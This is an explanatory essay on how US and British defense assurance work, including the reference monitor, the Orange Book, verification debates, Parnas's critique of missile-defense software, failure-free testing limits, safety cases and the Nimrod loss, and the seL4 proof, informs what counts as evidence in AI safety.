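# How defense assurance research has shaped what counts as evidence in AI safety

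## What assurance is and what kinds of evidence it uses

In engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. The word also covers the work of producing that confidence. Airlines, nuclear plants and armed forces depend on assurance because they run computer systems whose failure can kill people, and they have to decide in advance whether to trust those systems. For about half a century, US defense agencies have funded research on how to make that decision about software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers worried about advanced AI have faced the same decision about neural networks, and some turned to the defense research for methods and vocabulary.

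The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines system assurance as "justified confidence that the system functions as intended" and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical computing, set a more exact standard in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They require good reasons to believe that harmful behavior will stay below a stated rate, such as one failure in a million demands. By that standard, a developer can make a model far more reliable and still have no assurance if nobody has justified a bound on how often it fails. Builders design a high-assurance system so that they can give unusually strong evidence for its critical properties.

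Engineers work from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people need. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, phrase these as the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. Verification would find nothing wrong with this robot, because the fault is in the specification, which should have required a clean floor.

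A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Even when the proof is correct, a robot can behave badly because φ is false in the house where it works or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. More proof does not correct a wrong ψ, and Russell and colleagues point out that "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check the specification against.

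### Four kinds of evidence

Proof gives the strongest evidence but has the narrowest scope. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving, usually with machine checking, that it meets the specification. A much-cited success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to everything else in the machine. It keeps programs in separate partitions, so that an attacker who takes over one of them cannot use it to harm the rest. A proof of such a property covers every run of the program that satisfies the assumptions, including runs nobody thought to try. But proofs take a lot of labor. *Formal Methods Examples*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), lists scarce expertise and a large upfront investment among the drawbacks, and for decades the tools could handle only very small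 systems. AI adds another difficulty. Ordinary software runs on a machine that its designers know exactly, whereas a robot works in surroundings they know only in part, so much of the uncertainty moves into the proof's assumptions about the environment.

Testing is cheaper and widely understood, but there can be too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, and may miss whole classes of awkward inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

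In civil aviation, testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets the required failure rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should occur in the whole life of an aircraft type, or about one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the best estimate of its chance of surviving another n hours is about even. Showing the required reliability by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

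Airliners can still be certified because engineers have evidence about them beyond hours of testing. If careful design and analysis make engineers 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, then n failure-free hours support a prediction of roughly 10n more. Ten thousand hours of testing can then justify a first year of 100,000 hours across a small fleet, and that year's record helps to justify the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman accepts this kind of bootstrapping only if the prior confidence has grounds independent of the tests. The argument therefore works for an AI system only if someone can justify the initial 95 percent confidence on such grounds.

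Red-teaming tests a system by attacking it. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization's defenses. In AI, the term now also covers people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Attackers look for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones, so they find faults that random tests would miss. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret because the result depends on how skilled the attackers were and how much time and access they had.

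Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that engineers must stop treating a mechanism as a black box and examine its structure. To reinforce the point, he calculated that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with probability of about pᴺ. With 500 components at 99 percent each, that is less than 1 percent.

Inspecting ordinary software means reading its design and code. A neural network cannot be inspected this way because its behavior comes from numerical weights adjusted by training, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the thorough understanding that classical assurance demands infeasible for such systems at present. Two lines of research try to fill this gap. Explainable AI (XAI), the name of both a field and a DARPA program, aims to let users understand and suitably trust a model's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify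 the internal computations that cause a network's behavior. An XAI explanation may come from a second, simpler model fitted to the original's inputs and outputs. The manager of DARPA's program told AFCEA, a military communications association, that such a stand-in might not match the exact algorithm inside the black box. It can therefore help a user without revealing the real cause of an output. Mechanistic interpretability looks for that cause, but a finding about one part of a network is not evidence about the unexamined parts.

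Structured argument shows how the other kinds of evidence support a claim about a system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. "Assurance case" is the more general term, covering security and other properties too. The case has a main claim, and each claim is supported either by smaller claims or directly by evidence. To claim that the robot vacuum will not fall down the stairs of an ordinary house, its maker might need test results showing that the sensor detects a drop, a proof that the software always stops the wheels when the sensor fires, and some reason to think that the sensor works on dark carpet. The argument adds no new facts about the vacuum, but it can reveal that nobody has checked the sensor on dark carpet. A neat diagram can also make a weak case look strong, so Bloomfield and Rushby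 want critics to attack the argument itself and look for doubts that would overturn it. In 2024, researchers began drafting safety cases for the most capable AI models.

### How a DARPA program works

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) put the number of program managers at about 100. DARPA runs no laboratories, and the managers spend the money mainly through contracts with companies and universities. Each serves for roughly three to five years. DARPA (2016) presents this arrangement as a strength and notes that every manager's ID badge has an expiration date.

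Managers at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic science, generally inherit their programs and follow the rankings of review panels. A DARPA manager thinks up the program, chooses the teams and can end their funding, subject to approval from the agency's leadership. Some critics say that DARPA loses knowledge of past work when managers leave, so new managers fund work their predecessors already funded. Before a program is funded, its manager has to answer the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions that go back to a DARPA director of the 1970s. The last question is what mid-term and final "exams" will show whether the program has succeeded.

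The explainable AI program followed the usual sequence. DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on August 10, 2016, with David Gunning as program manager and a deadline of November 1. In his slides for prospective bidders, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected eight to twelve teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and twelve took part. Under the plan, the teams had 18 months to demonstrate their systems on test problems they chose themselves, followed by 30 months on common problems defined by an evaluator from outside the teams. The government supplied the evaluator and took no bids for the role. The evaluator was also to run existing machine learning methods as a baseline to beat.

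Claims that can be tested within a few years and scored on a common measure do well at DARPA, because a manager who leaves in four years needs results by then, and teams with quite different methods can compete only if they share a score. DARPA had learned the value of this in speech recognition. US funding for that field dried up in 1975, after an eminent engineer at Bell Labs had dismissed much of the work as glamour and deceit. In 1986 the DARPA manager Charles Wayne revived it by promising objective tests on shared data, with NIST as the neutral referee. Researchers complained about the constant tests at first, but then began to test themselves every hour. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, described the competitive evaluation of rival algorithms as the standard research paradigm in a wide range of fields. The leaderboards of today's machine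 learning belong to that tradition, so the habit of judging a model by its score also comes partly from defense research.

Such a program is well suited to testing a claim like "Analysts who see the explanations make better decisions", because an evaluator can have analysts use the system and count their correct decisions. It is not suited to claims like "This system will fail less than once in a billion hours" or "This specification captures what soldiers need". The explainable AI program reserved a place for one team to work on the psychological theory of explanation, but Gunning told bidders that the government evaluator would not evaluate that team's model.

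### Alignment researchers, frontier laboratories and the test for influence

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including future systems that may surpass people at most mental work. The article by Russell and colleagues grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI and became the basis of an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They rely mainly on behavioral evaluation, which means judging a model by what it does on chosen tasks or scenarios, without a proof or a full account of its internals. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "trustworthiness" perspective for attempts to gain confidence in the AI itself through training,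 built-in restrictions and examination. They lean toward "dependability", which means trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems. For existential risks they suggest a failure rate of around 10⁻¹², a thousand times stricter than the airliner standard, though they call all such figures speculative. Behavioral tests alone could not come close to showing that a system meets that rate.

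A similarity between defense research and AI safety is weak evidence of influence, because both fields also drew on civil aviation, nuclear safety and academic computer science. Dijkstra made his argument about testing at a Dutch university, so an AI researcher who repeats it today may not have been influenced by defense research at all. A claim of influence needs more specific evidence, such as an explicit citation, a grant or contract, a person who moved from one field to the other, or a borrowed term.

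Russell and colleagues cite seL4 and HACMS, the program behind DARPA's verified drones and helicopters, as examples of progress in verification. They also cite SAFE, another DARPA program, in their discussion of security. These citations show that they knew the work and thought it relevant, but not that anyone changed course because of it. Bloomfield and Rushby have a funding link to DARPA, since they wrote their report in support of its ANSR program. Kathleen Fisher, whose account of HACMS Russell and colleagues cite, worked at DARPA and now heads Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a program on mathematical assurance called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), she recalls her time at DARPA to explain why fixed terms work. This documents the transfer of a way of running research, but it would take separate evidence to show that a view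 about proof was transferred too.

Borrowed terms are the weakest of these traces, because researchers can pick up a word from a third field. A laboratory that writes a "safety case" may have taken the phrase from civil nuclear engineers without ever reading a defense report.

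## Proof, testing and argument in defense computing, 1972 to 2009

By the early 1970s the US Air Force kept secret files on computers that many people without full clearance also needed to use. The Air Force could give every user the highest clearance or run a separate computer for each level of secrecy, but both were expensive. In 1972 it hired a panel of computer scientists to work out how people with different clearances could safely share one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's plan and estimated that it could cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by perhaps 20 to 40 percent.

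The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines keep outsiders away, but they don't stop someone who is allowed to log in and write programs. Commercial operating systems offered little resistance, because their designers had planned for accidents and thought deliberate attack unrealistic. The Air Force knew this from "tiger teams", the red teams of the period. Every team the panel knew of had succeeded in breaking in. Anderson nonetheless called the value of such teams questionable, because their findings depend on who is on the team, and repairing the flaws gives no assurance that the team found them all. If a team failed to break in, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

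Marvin Schaefer worked for a contractor that sold break-in studies, in which a "tiger team" tried to get into a computer system. He later became chief scientist of the Pentagon's computer security center. In his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls that when a tiger team found no flaws in a system, vendors advertised this as a strength. A new team could generally get into the same system within a couple of weeks, often through a completely different kind of flaw. Patching didn't help much, because patches tended to open new holes.

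### The reference monitor and the Orange Book

Anderson's panel wanted to put decisions about access into one small mechanism, the reference monitor. The access rules can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or changing a file. The monitor checks every attempted access against the table and blocks any that the table does not allow.

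The mechanism must meet three conditions: nobody can tamper with it, no program can get around it, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The panel gave size as much weight as the other two because there would be no basis for certifying the system without a complete analysis. Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off, even when acting on a user's behalf. The operating system could not itself qualify as the mechanism because, at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, it was far too large for anyone to examine completely.

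Certifying a system would require proving that an abstract model of it was secure, then showing that the real system corresponded to the model. Unlike a tiger team's evidence, this kind requires designers to structure the system from the start so that someone can later argue convincingly that it is secure. Anderson thought there was little chance of adding security to a finished product.

The Pentagon turned these ideas into a grading scheme. In 1981 it set up a center at the National Security Agency to evaluate commercial products free of charge, and in August 1983 the center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The small group that wrote it included Anderson and Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had managed the 1972 study, so the study's influence on the Orange Book is well documented.

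The authors copied the format of their grades from bond ratings, and each class included the requirements of the classes below it. Some experts would have preferred a menu that let each product's developer choose the requirements suited to a particular use. Schell answered that military officers who buy computers know how to specify a purchase but cannot judge between competing technical ideas, so they needed a simple ranked scale.

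| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the grade for systems that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | User logins, and owners' control over who may use their files |
| C2 | A record of what each individual user does |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces whatever the users want |
| B2 | Labels on all visible objects, a model of the security policy and a search for hidden channels |
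| B3 | Evidence that the protection mechanism meets the reference monitor's conditions |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, verified against the security model |

An A1 system needed no features beyond those of a B3 system, but its developers had to give better evidence. They had to write a formal model of the security policy and prove it consistent, write a formal specification of the design, and show that the specification agreed with the model, using verification tools where such tools existed. An informal argument that the code matched the specification was enough. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, which required machine-checked proof about the code. The drafters removed it in January 1983 because nobody could yet meet its requirements. The seL4 team finished a proof of that kind in 2009.

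A1 developers also had to use formal techniques to look for covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the access rules do not cover. Suppose a program that reads secret files may not write to any unclassified file. It can still send a signal by filling the shared disk or leaving space on it. A second program, with no clearance, tries to save a file every second and reads "disk full" as a one and success as a zero. The secret gets out even though neither program has broken an access rule. Schaefer recalls that researchers found such channels even in components that worked exactly as specified, because some part of the system has to divide the disk and the processor among users. This was one reason researchers stopped calling these systems "secure" and began to call them "trusted".

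Few products ever reached A1, and Schaefer mostly blames the evaluations. The drafters thought their wording was precise, then found that they disagreed about what it meant. Evaluators had to settle each question through a formal ruling, which could take weeks or even years. The rulings nearly always added requirements, so vendors could not predict what an evaluation would cost or when it would end. Some gave up because their hardware had become obsolete while they waited. The all-or-nothing classes also produced odd results. Schaefer thinks KVM/370, one of the drafters' own examples of an A1 system, would have received a D because its security kernel could not distinguish between individual users inside a virtual machine.

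Many customers found the secrecy rules confusing, and Schaefer could not persuade most of the center's own managers to use the products it had rated. Some buyers demanded more assurance than they needed, asking for A1 at closed sites where a B1 system would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, which did not exist. When the Air Force tried to require B2, a procurement officer refused because only one product, Multics, had earned that grade and the requirement would have shut out competitors. Schaefer helped write the criteria and still defends their system of grades, so he may be inclined to blame the way others applied it. But his account suggests that expensive evidence needs a buyer willing to wait and pay for it, and that even the Pentagon was often unwilling.

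### Do program proofs deserve belief?

The A1 grade rested on the assumption that a formal proof about a system is a good reason to trust it. Computer scientists were arguing about that assumption while the Pentagon drafted its criteria.

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) traces program proofs back to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct. Robert Floyd published a general method in 1967. The prover attaches a statement to chosen points in the program and shows that if the statement holds at one point, it holds at the next one the program reaches. To show that the program stops, the prover looks for a whole number that gets smaller on every trip around a loop and never falls below zero.

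De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail. The US Army had partly funded their research, so defense money was supporting critics of verification as well as its practitioners. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use the result elsewhere. Publication alone is not enough. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the fatal flaw. They argued that nobody would read, restate and reuse a program verification in this way. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, and doubted that anyone could be made to read the verification.

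They also objected that the specifications of real software are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. Real programs also change all the time, and since one altered line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think that an old verification would carry over to the new version. They feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail leave out the provisions for failure. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

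The journal printed the replies in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, compared programmers who rely on tests with geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. He wrote that a program without a demonstration of its correctness was a conjecture, and that a journal should publish it only if it was exceptionally interesting. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University disputed the claim that nobody gets excited about a verification, with a story about a colleague who could not work out why a program for sorting 100 numbers ever stopped. The program steps forward through the list, swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, and steps back after a swap, so its position moves back and forth. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he saw the answer, and he drove back to tell his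 colleague.

Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. The quantity 2U − I + 99 then falls every round. If the program steps forward without a swap, I rises by one and the quantity falls by one. If it swaps and steps back, U and I each fall by one, so the quantity again falls by one. A swap at the start of the list, where the program cannot step back, lowers the quantity by three. The quantity starts no higher than 9,998 and cannot go below zero, so the program must stop within 10,000 rounds whatever numbers it has to sort, which no amount of testing on sample lists could establish.

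De Millo and his coauthors replied that an eleven-line sorting program is compact and interesting, and that they had never denied that people read proofs about algorithms. They doubted that Maurer would feel the same about a report-writing program in an accounting package. Maurer had a better answer to the point about reading. Programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. If a trustworthy program can check a proof, it matters much less that the proof is 20,000 lines long and dull.

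Maurer conceded that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not what users want. He expected verified programs to still make mistakes such as mailing a check for $0.00. He said he could prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective.

The critics ended their response by saying that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as informal testing. In 1979 that was a fair complaint. Forty years later, Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, looked back on the paper with mixed feelings and asked again who proves that the specification is correct. A reader replied with the sort of evidence that had once been missing. Researchers had tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one they tried, including CompCert, whose middle stages have a machine-checked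 proof. After six processor-years of testing, they had found no bugs in the part that the proof covers. A compiler, unlike a payroll system, has a stable and fairly exact specification, so the result supports Maurer on proof but does not answer the objection about specifications. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credited the 1979 paper with excellent observations. He complained that it had contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with the most naive believers in it, though he granted that there had been quite a few of those.

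The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the dispute with a different objection. *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguished algorithms, which are abstract and therefore open to proof, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical machine. Whether a particular chip behaves as the axioms assume is a question of fact that logic cannot answer. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, replied that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, since verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Both sides could be right, because a verification theorem holds only if its assumptions do, including the assumption that the hardware works. Fetzer's argument counts only against claims that leave this assumption unstated.

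Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the VIPER microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and the ministry promoted it as having a proven design. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the chip, sued in 1991 on the ground that no such proof existed. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge had to decide what a proof is. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts the dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of program verification, and found that experts disagreed on the question. Some accepted any argument rigorous enough to convince a mathematician, while others insisted on a complete formal derivation that a machine could check. A customer told that a system is "proven" needs to know which kind of proof the speaker means and exactly what the theorem covers.

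### Parnas and the software that nobody could test

In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. David Parnas, a prominent software engineer who had spent years helping the Navy with aircraft software, joined a panel that advised the program on computing. He resigned in mid-1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the essays he submitted with his resignation. He insisted that his conclusions did not rest on political judgments.

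Parnas's argument starts from how software differs from most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds ten tons and twelve tons will almost certainly hold eleven, because small changes in load have small effects. Engineers can therefore test a few points and trust the ones in between. Software has an enormous number of internal states, and a program can work in one state and fail in a neighboring one. Parnas used this point against tests, as De Millo and his coauthors had earlier used it against proofs.

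Parnas argued that programs become reliable in practice because people use them, run into failures and correct them. The New York Times (1985) quoted his memorandums: "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable." Missile defense software could not go through this process, because its first realistic trial would be a nuclear war, which might last 30 minutes and leave no time to correct anything. Proof could not replace use either, because a proof needs a specification, and nobody on the American side could specify the warheads and decoys that an enemy would choose. Parnas needed to show only that nobody would have good reason to rely on the software, not that it would fail. He said in an interview that the worst of it was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it."

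Supporters of the program had several answers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed exhaustive simulated attacks and pointed out that a computer cannot distinguish a simulation from the real thing. But a simulation contains only the attacks its designers have thought of, and Parnas was worried about the others. Some computer scientists replied that no law of computer science rules out reliable software that cannot be tested in war. Others noted that people rely on airliners and nuclear forces, though no airliner has flown through the worst turbulence imaginable and no nuclear force has operated under nuclear attack. The airliner is a weak comparison if Parnas was right about continuity, since engineers can extrapolate from moderate to severe turbulence. Nuclear forces are a better comparison, but people have relied on them without knowing whether they would work, which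 is what Parnas objected to.

The remaining members of Parnas's panel answered him at the end of 1985. They reported that the software was feasible if the designers divided the defense into many loosely coordinated units, because small-scale tests of the units could then support conclusions about the whole. Like Anderson's panel, they proposed changing the design so that evidence about it could be obtained. Charles Seitz, one of the members, defended this view against Parnas in a public debate that year, which Bowyer (2002) made the core of a teaching module on the ethics of safety-critical software. Parnas doubted that the units would be independent, since they would have to exchange information about the same attack. Tests of single units could not settle that question. *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a study for the program, later found a gap between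 the testing that the system needed and the technology its builders could expect to have.

Missile defense had depended on computers since the 1950s, but this argument became prominent only in 1985. The historian Rebecca Slayton explains the delay in *Arguments That Count* (2013). The physicists who advised the government had equations for radar and rockets but no accepted way to analyze the risks of complex software, so they assessed what they could calculate. Computer professionals raised the software problem against an earlier missile defense in 1969, to little effect. By the 1980s their field had its own body of knowledge, and officials and the public took them seriously as experts. On Slayton's account, a risk can go unexamined for decades because no profession has an authoritative way to talk about it.

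### How far failure-free testing can go

Parnas made his case in words, but two papers from 1993 used mathematics to show how little a test record without failures can establish. They were *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by the British reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

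If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which such a run would have had a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. For T = 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years, the bound is about 3 failures per 100,000 hours. The target in civil aviation is at most about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so the bound is about 30,000 times too high. Lowering it to the target would take about three billion hours without a failure.

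An engineer may want to know something more direct, namely the chance that the system will survive the next t hours. Answering that takes an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test began. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, the probability density of λ after T clean hours is T·e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over that density gives

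∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

After 100,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is one half, and the chance of a billion is about 1 in 10,000. The formula is T/(T + t), where T is the number of hours tested and t is the number of hours ahead. A single failure during the test squares this, lowering the chance of another 100,000 hours without failure to one quarter. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a talk on aircraft that use machine learning, Rushby chose 100,000 hours for the same illustration because that is roughly how much testing an aircraft maker can do.

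These figures are already generous, because they depend on assumptions that often fail in practice. The test conditions have to match the conditions of use, and the testers have to notice every failure. The failure rate has to stay constant, which it will not if the surroundings change. The software also has to stay the same, and strictly speaking, fixing a bug produces a new program with no record. The model does not hold at all against attackers, because they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure. The flat prior is also a choice, and a pessimistic one for a well-built system.

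Having several teams write the same program separately, then putting the versions' outputs to a vote, could get around the limit if the versions failed independently, because their small failure probabilities could then be multiplied to get a tiny one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in 1986 with 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defense. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli added that showing independence to the required degree would take about as much testing as showing the reliability itself.

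That leaves evidence about how people built the system. Rushby writes the chance of surviving n hours as

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that the software has no faults at all and f is its chance of failing in any one hour if it does have faults. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first stays where it is. If a thorough examination of the requirements, design and code justifies p = 0.9, the chance of survival never falls below 90 percent, even over a billion hours. That is still not enough for a regulator who certifies ten types of aircraft, because one of the ten will probably have faults. The operating record then has to show that such faults rarely cause failures. Rushby observes that machine learning supplies none of the usual material for estimating p. There are no explicit requirements and no readable design, only training data.

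The weak point in this approach is that p is a judgment. Rushby described a conundrum in an earlier talk, *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (2013). The standard for aircraft software sets 28 objectives for functions that may fail once in a thousand hours and 66 for those that may fail once in a billion. But the objectives concern correct development, and it is not obvious how 38 more of them make failure a million times rarer. He answers that the extra work gives engineers more confidence that the software was already correct, rather than making it more correct. That confidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Nuclear engineers who want a protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands traditionally test it to that figure. If the way the software was developed justified nine-to-one confidence that it had no critical faults, testing to one failure in 1,000 would be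 enough. Yet Rushby says he does not know whether airliners' good record comes from the development standard or from the huge amount of testing that their makers also do but claim no formal credit for.

Software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, because the fuel computers had let certain tanks run almost empty. The system gave control to whichever of its two fuel computers appeared healthier, but the one it selected could no longer send commands. The backups stayed off because neither computer had reported a total failure. Rushby traces every aircraft incident involving software to flawed requirements rather than faulty programming, so a proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded in each case.

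### The safety case and the Nimrod

Somebody therefore has to argue that the requirements are right, that the tests resemble real use and that the theorems are about the actual machine. Safety cases are meant to set out that argument. According to Rushby, safety cases and formal proofs both go from premises to a conclusion, but whoever writes a safety case must also explain why anyone should believe the premises and whether the formal conclusion means what people take it to mean.

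Safety cases developed in Britain's civil nuclear industry. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament introduced licenses that required operators to justify the safety of their own plants to government inspectors. The operator, who knew the plant best, had to foresee what could go wrong, a task that would otherwise fall to a regulator writing detailed rules for every site. The inspectors looked for weaknesses in the operator's reasoning. Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the official inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations.

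The Ministry of Defence arrived at the same approach after first calling for proof. In 1991 it issued two interim standards, 00-55, which called for formal methods in safety-critical software, and 00-56, on hazard analysis. By 2004 the ministry had merged the software standard into a new edition of 00-56 and no longer prescribed particular techniques. Contractors could choose their evidence, but they had to assemble it into a safety case. Under the standard's definition, the argument must provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". Researchers who write safety cases for AI models still quote this definition.

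Under the new standard, engineers could use proof where it helped and tests where they had no proof. The standard also relied heavily on reviewers' judgment. A verification tool rejects a proof with a missing step, but a safety case is "compelling" if its reviewers find it so, and they may be busy, underqualified or eager to get the aircraft into service.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had accepted it. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. The fire had most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. Haddon-Cave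 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have caught this danger. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and the customer had not noticed.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on an assumption the people involved shared from the start, that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The arithmetic of 1993 shows how little such a failure-free record shows about future safety. Part of the record also predated two changes to the aircraft that contributed to the danger. Engineers had added a further hot-air system around 1979 and permanent equipment for refueling in the air in 1989.

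He wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and have the people who operate the aircraft help write them, since outside consultants had too often produced long documents that nobody used. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming that the aircraft was safe.

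## DARPA's verified drones and helicopters, 2009 to 2017

On July 29, 2009, the seL4 team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof about the code of a working operating system kernel. Three years later, DARPA started a program to find out whether proofs like this could keep attackers out of an aircraft.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can defeat the protections around every other program. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that their kernel's C code refines its specification, which means that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. They treated the specification and the code as two machines that move from state to state, and defined a relation R that matches states of one with states of the other. Writing s for a state of the code and σ for a state of the specification,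 they proved this for every step the code can take:

if R(σ, s) holds and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

Suppose the specification has a set of waiting programs, and the code stores them as a chain of records in memory, each pointing to its neighbors. R holds only if the chain contains exactly the members of the set. The specification can remove a program in one step, but the code has to change several pointers, and the proof must show that the chain matches the set again afterwards. If the two machines match at the start and every step preserves the match, they stay matched however long the kernel runs.

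Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. One might be that each record in a chain points back to the one before it. The team had to check each invariant against the whole kernel, because a stray change to memory anywhere could break it.

The team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, about 11 proving it correct, and another nine on proof tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which Trustworthy Systems, the team's research group, counts 7,500 as verified. The proof was 200,000 lines long. DARPA's managers later quoted 480,000 lines, which was the total in 2014, after the team had added proofs about security.

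Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the cost of building and proving the kernel at $362 per line of code. They compared this with the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book. The industry's rule of thumb for its second-highest level was $1,000 per line, and even the highest level did not require a formal link between design and code. (The 2009 paper had said $10,000, which the team later called an embarrassing typo.)

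The verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 before the verification began in earnest. The critics of 1979 had complained that nobody could show that verification worked even as well as informal testing. These counts are some evidence that it did, although a determined test team would probably have found more than 16 defects.

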